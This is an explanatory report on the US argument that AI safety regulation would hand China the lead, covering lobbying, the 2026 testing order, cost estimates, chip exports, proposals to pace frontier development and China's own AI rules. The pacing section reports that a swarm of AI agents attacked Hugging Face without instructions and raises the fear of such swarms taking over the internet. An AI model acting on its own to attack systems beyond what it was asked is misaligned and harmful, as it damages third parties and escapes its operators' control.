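# Would AI regulation let China win? A dispute in US policy

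## How China entered the American argument over AI rules

The race argument is the claim that US rules on artificial intelligence would slow American companies enough to let China take the lead. American executives, investors and politicians have used some version of it since about 2018 to oppose proposals ranging from privacy law to safety tests for the most capable AI systems. Several specialists on China reject the argument, saying that China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States regulates its own, that Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and that the Chinese government may want something other than the lead from the technology.

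The argument about China had an unusually visible effect on 21 May 2026. President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The plan followed the debut of Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic with an alarming ability to find software flaws. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned that morning. He reportedly feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing,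 slow American releases and give China the lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models.

On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order anyway, without a ceremony. It reduced the 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had asked for 14. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only one other notable change, an extra cabinet member in the chain of consultation. Press reports, including O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), described the 30 days as a test before public release. But in the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*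 (2026), the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", meaning the outside organisations that get a model early. Both versions expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

America's position relative to China can hardly have changed in twelve days. The race argument therefore only shortened a voluntary test by sixty days. That helps developers somewhat, because companies that take part release their products later than those that do not, as Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede.

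### The terms of the dispute

Compute is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one that is among the most generally capable at a given time, and building one takes a lot of compute. Export controls are US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which the Biden administration greatly widened in October 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

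A fast follower is a country or company that stays close behind the leader by reproducing its advances. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in the same general way. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a large part of the help came from knowing that the approach worked. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

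Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy, as distinct from its invention. A country can lead in one and trail in the other, so saying it is "ahead in AI" means little without specifying which.

### From a Chinese plan to an American super PAC

American worry about a race dates from July 2017, when China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018). No American AI rule was at stake yet, but Sam Altman of OpenAI used the race that year to seek public funding. He told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the argument,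 takes this account from the New Yorker.

Facebook's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, used the worry about China to argue against regulation. He testified to the Senate in April 2018, after Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked for Trump's campaign, harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. Senators were considering the CONSENT Act, a bill on personal data, and possible limits on facial recognition. Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for facial recognition, but said that they must remain free to innovate "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reports that his notes for the hearing, which a photographer captured, went further and included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The claim about facial recognition had some basis. VentureBeat noted that the Chinese start-up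 SenseTime had just become the most valuable AI start-up in the world, and that its rival Face++ had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a computer-vision contest. But Quartz attributed China's strength largely to the backing of a government that wanted the technology for surveillance, and looser consent rules in America would not have given American companies that backing. Congress passed neither the CONSENT Act nor a limit on facial recognition.

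In 2021 opponents used the same reasoning against a group of House antitrust bills, which also failed to become law. An industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook said the bills threatened national security because they would restrict mergers by American companies but not by foreign ones. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar argument in a letter. According to a Politico investigation cited in AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), all twelve had ties to organisations that the large technology companies funded or were linked to.

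Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, brought the argument into government as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created. Its final report, published in March 2021, declared that "we must win the AI competition" with China and called China an AI peer in many areas. The report mostly proposed spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In an interview that year, Schmidt said it was better to wait until something bad happens before regulating, because China "is not busy stopping things because of regulation". The newsletter Navigating AI Risks, which quotes the remark, also reports that Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies in 2021 wiped about $1 trillion off their market value. Schmidt objected again in October 2022, when the White House published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In April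 2023 he opposed a proposed six-month halt to training the most powerful models, which no leading company went on to observe, because it would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023).

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models, but he also warned that bad regulation could slow American industry while China or someone else moved faster. Congress did not create the agency. The same year, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He was asking for faster military adoption, not opposing any rule. In June 2023, three China specialists, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, published in *Foreign Affairs* the best-known early reply to the argument that regulation would let China win.

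The first big fight over a rule for frontier models came in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether their models could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and keep a way to shut them down. Those who neglected these duties would have been liable if severe harm followed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, had already called Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. An open letter from entrepreneurs and researchers made the same prediction as the website, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in a column in the Taipei Times. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but argued that Congress should make such laws. The legislature passed the bill,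 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how dangerous their use was. A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The argument became federal policy in 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Sacks said that the Biden order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by saying the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance". It called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraged state laws on AI.

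The meaning of winning had shifted. Much of the Biden team feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, which was a reason to deny China chips. Sacks took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology, and that goal favored selling chips.

Supporters of blocking state laws have had less success. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. A trade association leader called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements told viewers not to let China get the upper hand. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried to block state laws by executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) again justified a single national policy by the goal of American dominance. The Justice Department has since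 joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. As of June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state laws, while New York and California continued to legislate, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Leading the Future uses the argument about China in elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched this super PAC, a campaign fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums, in August 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It targets politicians who might vote for AI rules rather than any single bill.

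The China claim probably defeated fewer of these rules than the list suggests. Congress passes few technology laws of any kind, and Newsom gave a different reason for his decision. The cancelled signing of May 2026 is the clearest case, because the person with the power to decide gave China as the reason.

### Who has an interest in the answer

Many who make the race argument would be subject to the rules, or own shares in companies that would be. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Meta, Facebook's parent, has launched two super PACs of its own and funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race with China. The race also gives the government a reason to buy from military suppliers such as Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. But the industry is divided. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the testing order that Sacks helped to stop.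 Anthropic also wants tighter chip export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided.

The critics have financial backers too. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. It is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its history of the race argument. It has also funded two think tanks, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner works. But its money has not gone only to critics. According to Transformer, people from the Georgetown centre helped design the 2022 export controls, and both think tanks contributed to the Biden administration's belief in a race to AGI. The foundation also once gave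 OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

Some people without foundation grants also want rules. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists urged the president to make testing mandatory. None of these interests shows whether American rules would help China.

### What "China isn't racing" can mean

Critics often answer the race argument by saying that China isn't racing. This answer combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

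Three different claims about China are used to answer the worry that regulation would let it win. The first is that China is behind. If so, American companies can accept some delay, but no more than their lead allows, and none if the gap closes. The second is that China also regulates AI. This bears on whether rules and rapid progress can go together, and it could be true even if China had caught up. The third is that China's government cares more about spreading the use of AI than about reaching AGI first. Even if that is true now, it doesn't settle what Beijing might do if its aims changed, or what Chinese companies might build on their own.

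The critics differ over which of these claims they make. Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that China was well behind and that it was willing to restrain its own industry. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, instead emphasizes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China "largely caught up" during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules, even if American companies have lately regained some ground. If China's catching up shows that regulation and progress are compatible, it also weakens any argument that relies on China being behind. Transformer relies mainly on the difference in goals, and cites China's national AI Plus plan, which does not mention AGI.

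Arbel and Tokson object that the contest has no finish line, since whatever one side discovers soon leaks to the other. On that view, even if China were close behind, lightly regulated and just as ambitious, a rule that delayed American companies by a few months would not give China a lasting advantage.

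## The case that US safety rules would hand China the lead

People who make the race argument think a delay of a few months could matter a lot. Marc Andreessen set out the reasons in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Most of the essay dismisses fears about AI, but he took one risk seriously, that China would win. He wrote that China treats AI as a tool of "authoritarian population control" and intends to spread it across the world (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He pointed to the countries where Chinese companies build phone networks, and to apps such as TikTok. His remedy was to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance". He closed with Ronald Reagan's Cold War line, "We win, they lose" (Guzman, 2023).

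### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four premises. The first is that AI will determine which countries are rich and militarily strong. The second is that China is close behind the United States and wants to export its form of government along with its AI. The third is that rules burden American companies, especially start-ups and the developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The fourth is that early rules are hard to undo, so even mild ones are a mistake.

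Andreessen defended the claim about power in a June 2025 podcast interview, where he compared the "two-horse race" with the Cold War and predicted that AI would become a "control layer" over every part of life (*Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying in June 2026 that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he was saying that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

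This argument is probably too strong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it lets one country do something the other can't counter, which a lead of a few points on a benchmark may not do. Still, Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

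The claim that China is close behind the US in AI is easier to defend than the claim that it means to export its political system through AI. The essay *America First* describes Chinese open models as only months behind the frontier. But a country can sell cheap models abroad without planning to export its political system.

Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from economics to describe supporters of AI rules. Under Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from it. He thought that people sincerely worried about AI were the new Baptists and large AI companies the new bootleggers, since expensive rules keep out competitors. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, his plan is that large companies and start-ups should both build AI without government interference, and open-source AI should spread without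 barriers.

He has a point about open-source developers, who would find it harder to meet a duty to prevent misuse because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Bessent also told Congress that the administration wants more American open models to compete with China's (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). But the burden on start-ups depends on how legislators write the rule. California's SB 1047, for example, had a cost threshold that very few start-ups would have reached.

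Andreessen argued that once a government has a system for restricting the worst content AI models produce, officials and activists will keep extending it. The same reasoning could apply to safety tests. California is one counterexample, since the state passed a lighter law after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed "some guardrails", but said that losing the American edge to China would be a national security threat. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports both remarks. Johnson's position is more useful to test because it allows for some rules, leaving open how much a given rule would slow American companies.

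### What safety laws would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports the AI safety movement, tried to estimate how much safety rules would shrink the US lead. He wrote that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China in 2025, which he took to be a lead of one to two years. He weighed that lead against the safety bills then under discussion, including California's SB 53 (the lighter law that followed the veto) and New York's RAISE Act. Broadly, these bills require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about dangerous results.

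Such testing is cheap compared with training. Alexander put the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed a large company $25 million for similar work and expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he expected campaigners to seek next. If American companies could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these laws, a 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

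Alexander doesn't convert this into time, but his figures allow a rough conversion. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same number of days to a lead. If a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of T days, a 2% rise in costs shortens it by T × log₁₀(1.02), or about 0.0086T. That is about three days if T is one year and six if T is two years. A company could also pay the extra 2% and lose no time.

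The estimated loss is so small that the inputs could be badly wrong and the race argument would still fail. If the laws added 10% to costs, the US would lose two to four weeks of its lead. Alexander also considers a worse case, in which ten rules each add 10%. Compounded, they would multiply costs by about 2.6 and use up five to ten months of the lead. That would matter, but the bills he examined contain nothing close to it.

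A bigger problem is that he measures everything in money. His 1% includes an allowance for delay, but delay doesn't shrink as budgets grow. A company that must hold up a training run for a month while an auditor finishes loses that month whether the run costs $1 billion or $50 billion. Similarly, few people can test a frontier model well, and a company that moves them from research to compliance can't replace them quickly. His estimate is therefore much better evidence about disclosure and testing rules than about any law that requires official approval before training can continue.

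Alexander accepts that stricter laws could change the answer, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage and the United States could no longer rely on its lead in compute.

Alexander also excludes rules on the people who use AI, and here he partly agrees with the opponents of regulation. As he describes it, Colorado's 2024 law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess each year whether the AI discriminates, notify the people affected and let them appeal. These requirements don't add to the cost of training a model, but they could discourage a small business from using AI at all. Alexander thinks China's best chance is to deploy slightly weaker models faster. If he is right, a law on hiring software could help China more than a law on catastrophic risk, although nobody has measured the effect.

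Safety rules might even help the American position. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make it harder to smuggle them to China. Alexander also argues that modest rules could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones. These benefits are as speculative as the drawbacks, and requiring developers to report on their security doesn't ensure that it is good. But the estimated delay is only a few days, so a small benefit could outweigh it.

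### Delaying a release is not delaying training

The dispute over the 2026 testing order was about time rather than money. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US leads in AI research and development by a few months. By that estimate, the 90 days in the draft order look like most of the lead, and even the 30 days in the final order look like a substantial part of it.

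The comparison is misleading because a model awaiting release already exists, and its developer can use it internally and train the next one in the meantime. *America First* likewise argues that publishing new capabilities more slowly need not slow internal progress much. If every model comes out 30 days late, the public stays 30 days behind rather than falling further behind with each release. The delay also makes Chinese companies wait longer for a model they can distil.

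During the 30-day wait, the developer earns nothing from the model and learns nothing from the public's use of it, and a Chinese rival may win customers who would have chosen the American product. This matters most to people who define winning as market share. It would matter more widely if the lost revenue left companies unable to pay for their next training run, but a 30-day delay seems unlikely to do that.

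A rule that barred developers from using a new model internally until testing ended could come closer to delaying training. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so keeping a new model from a company's own researchers would slow their work on the next one. The 2026 order does not bar internal use during testing.

### The dispute over selling chips

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of neglecting a much larger threat to the American lead, advanced chips reaching China. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If Washington also allowed sales of the advanced chip then under discussion, it would add about twice as much. In one of the institute's scenarios,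 aggressive exports leave China ahead.

On the same rough scale, going from ten times China's compute to twice as much would set the US back eight to seventeen months, compared with three to six days for the safety laws. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the institute projected the compute each country would add in one year, not the total it owns, but the effect of the smaller compute advantage would still be far larger.

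Alexander's main example is David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the chip controls. Sacks's answer is based on his goal of having the world run on American technology. On this view, a Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips also comes to depend on their software, while a ban leads it to buy from Chinese chip-makers such as Huawei instead.

Alexander doubts that the dependence would last. He argues that China wants to make its own chips whatever America sells, and would use the imports while it learned. Others defend chip sales by saying that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, or that a very large American lead would frighten Beijing into working harder. Alexander replies that either claim would also be a reason to welcome rules that slowed American companies, yet the people who make them don't draw that conclusion.

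Sacks can consistently favour chip exports and oppose release delays if winning means selling the most technology, because exports help sales and delays hurt them. But he then can't also rely on the fear that China will build the most powerful model first, since selling China chips makes that more likely. Many people who make the race argument oppose any chip sales to China, so the charge that Sacks is inconsistent is little evidence against their argument.

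The administration has since moved some way towards Sacks's position. It still restricts the most advanced chips but has given Nvidia's H200 a rare exemption, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 观察者网. The institute's twofold figure was for the chip Alexander called the best on the market for its price, so we can't assume it applies to the H200. Anthropic takes the opposite view from Sacks, arguing that America's main task is to avoid squandering its lead in compute.

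### A slowdown on purpose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long accepted much of the race argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spending six months of it on safety.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the US industry use its lead over China to improve its models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

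He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take long enough to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm it, not that companies would halt training. His plan has three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed itself to, gives evaluators much the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

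According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies.

The race argument has much more force against pacing than against testing, because pacing is meant to slow development, while a testing law does so only as a side effect that lawmakers can try to reduce. Pacing also slows the research itself, so a company can't make up the time by working on its next model. If AI is helping to build its successors, a company that slows down also loses some of the help it would have had later. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But if the US lead is only a few months, he can't have that extra year and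 stay within his own limit unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

Parrack thinks the United States can accept this anyway, because its real advantage is compute, and it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could therefore let China draw closer, match China's speed with part of its chips, and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

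This is a good answer as long as the US keeps its advantage in compute. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies couldn't. The first possibility makes the dispute with Sacks more important, because large chip sales would remove the advantage that makes pacing feasible.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but nobody knows how much of its progress depends on copying. If little of it does, China would catch up almost as fast as if the American slowdown had not affected it. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

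Trump replied within two days, posting that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In the same post, quoted in Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman also backed Amodei, although Musk had reportedly lobbied against the testing order in May.

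Sacks told the AI leaders that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. But a company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to American competitors, and an agreement among the companies could break antitrust law. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says the government would have to remove such barriers and make sure nobody defected. Leicht warns that a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before.

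On 29 September, Trump and leading AI executives agreed to voluntary safety standards that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but his administration set up a dialogue with Beijing. Bessent said in November that the two governments would exchange testing practices and communicate about serious incidents, but ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither has committed to slowing down.

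In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as an example of growing demands, since Anthropic had long asked for risk assessments and now wanted limits on speed.

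In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that the proposal was too weak. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

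## The reply from China's own rules

How much delay the United States can risk depends on how close behind China is. In their June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding granted that it would hurt American interests if regulation crippled the US AI industry while unregulated Chinese companies flourished. But they argued that Chinese companies were years behind American ones and already much more heavily regulated.

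### The 2023 article

The article was mainly about large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Chinese researchers told the authors that their country's models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Ding gave a somewhat shorter lag the same month in the interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, saying Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

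"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" argued that hype had hidden China's lag. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0 in 2021, Forbes marvelled that it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Parameters are the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information, and adding more does little good without more data and compute. WuDao also combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu's Ernie Bot was presented as China's answer to ChatGPT, but its launch event consisted of prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic arithmetic.

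Chinese labs also depended on foreign research and chips. They mostly reproduced and adjusted work published abroad, and the authors compared them to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The authors found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese-made ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have used much less compute than good practice called for.

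Chinese developers also had to comply with censorship rules, while American companies faced nothing similar. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers have no precise way to remove a topic from a model, so making it avoid politics also makes it less useful in general. Rules already in force required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and a draft from April 2023 would have made developers verify the truth of both training data and output.

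The paper ended by warning that an inflated view of Chinese AI could stop Congress from passing rules the United States needed. It compared this to the Cold War, when American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which later proved fictional. The comparison applies only if the fear of Chinese AI is inflated, so the argument would need updating if Chinese models improved.

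### How China's rules work

China has regulated AI one application at a time. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the first of the three main regulations to a 2017 backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Algorithms decided what those apps showed people, and the Communist Party feared losing control of public discussion. The resulting regulation, finished at the end of 2021, orders platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". It also lets users turn off recommendations and gives some protection to delivery workers scheduled by algorithms.

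This regulation created a registry that later ones reuse. Developers of algorithms that could sway public opinion must tell the government how they trained the algorithms and on which datasets, and must carry out their own security assessment. The second regulation covers deepfakes and other synthetic media. It requires clear labels on content that might mislead people and real-name registration for users. The government completed it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

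China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in April 2023 in response to ChatGPT. The draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could reliably meet. Toner, Xiao and Ding had only this draft to work from. In his interview, Ding correctly expected the government to soften it but keep the censorship. Chinese scholars published suggested changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that the final text of July 2023 reflected many of the suggestions, though they still call the regime highly burdensome.

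Under the final rules, developers must register a model and test it before releasing it to the public. According to Sheehan, they ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". They must also screen the training data in a similar way. A 90% pass mark is demanding, but engineers can work towards it, unlike a general requirement to be truthful.

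The rules did slow companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses, much as Ding had predicted. The waits have probably shortened since. The regulator registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. Some of that increase must be due to more applicants and a full year of registrations, but Sheehan also reports that officials have learned how the technology works from frequent meetings with companies, and that this has made enforcement more reasonable.

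Singer and Sheehan think the softening of the draft fits a longer pattern in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind in technology and tightens it when it feels strong. From 2020 to late 2022, Chinese companies dominated the world facial recognition market, and the government felt free to punish its technology industry. It fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the stock-market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, at the last minute. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as its economy slowed and the United States restricted chip sales. Beijing softened the draft, gave its economic planning agency more say over AI and delayed a comprehensive AI law.

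DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored official confidence, and controls began to tighten again. From that September, new rules required labels on all AI-generated content. Provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports. But the economy was still weak, so Singer and Sheehan were unsure how far the tightening would go.

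### How far behind China is now

The 2023 article allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", and within two years Chinese AI had done so. DeepSeek, a little-known company connected to a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that R1 took about a fifth as much compute to train as GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, yet R1 scored well above GPT-4 on the group's index of general capability. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value after R1's release. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts DeepSeek as one of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

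The chip shortage mattered less than the article implied. Singer and Sheehan judge that the 2022 export controls had only a modest effect in these years because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that the controls allowed.

China still hadn't taken the lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, well short of the two or three years that Chinese researchers had described. Toner also revised the estimate in September 2025, when she told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that R1 had seemed to close most of the gap but that OpenAI had since moved further ahead. She put the gap at "something like" nine months, and possibly more.

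The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI used a method from educational testing in which each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

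DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's newest, GPT-5.5, on mathematics competitions. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, which DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for. A lag of eight months may also sound smaller than it is, since GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task on CAISI's scale.

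In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and estimates of America's AI lead over China fell again. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that China "has caught up in frontier AI". The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously put the gap at perhaps three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and added that "the months are denser now", since models improve more in each one.

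K3 did much worse at hacking, a skill that matters for national security. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best models did so for about 20, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

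But the gap in hacking ability had been narrowing even before K3. The UK's AI Security Institute compares closed models with open ones, and the two leading open models it tested were Chinese. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

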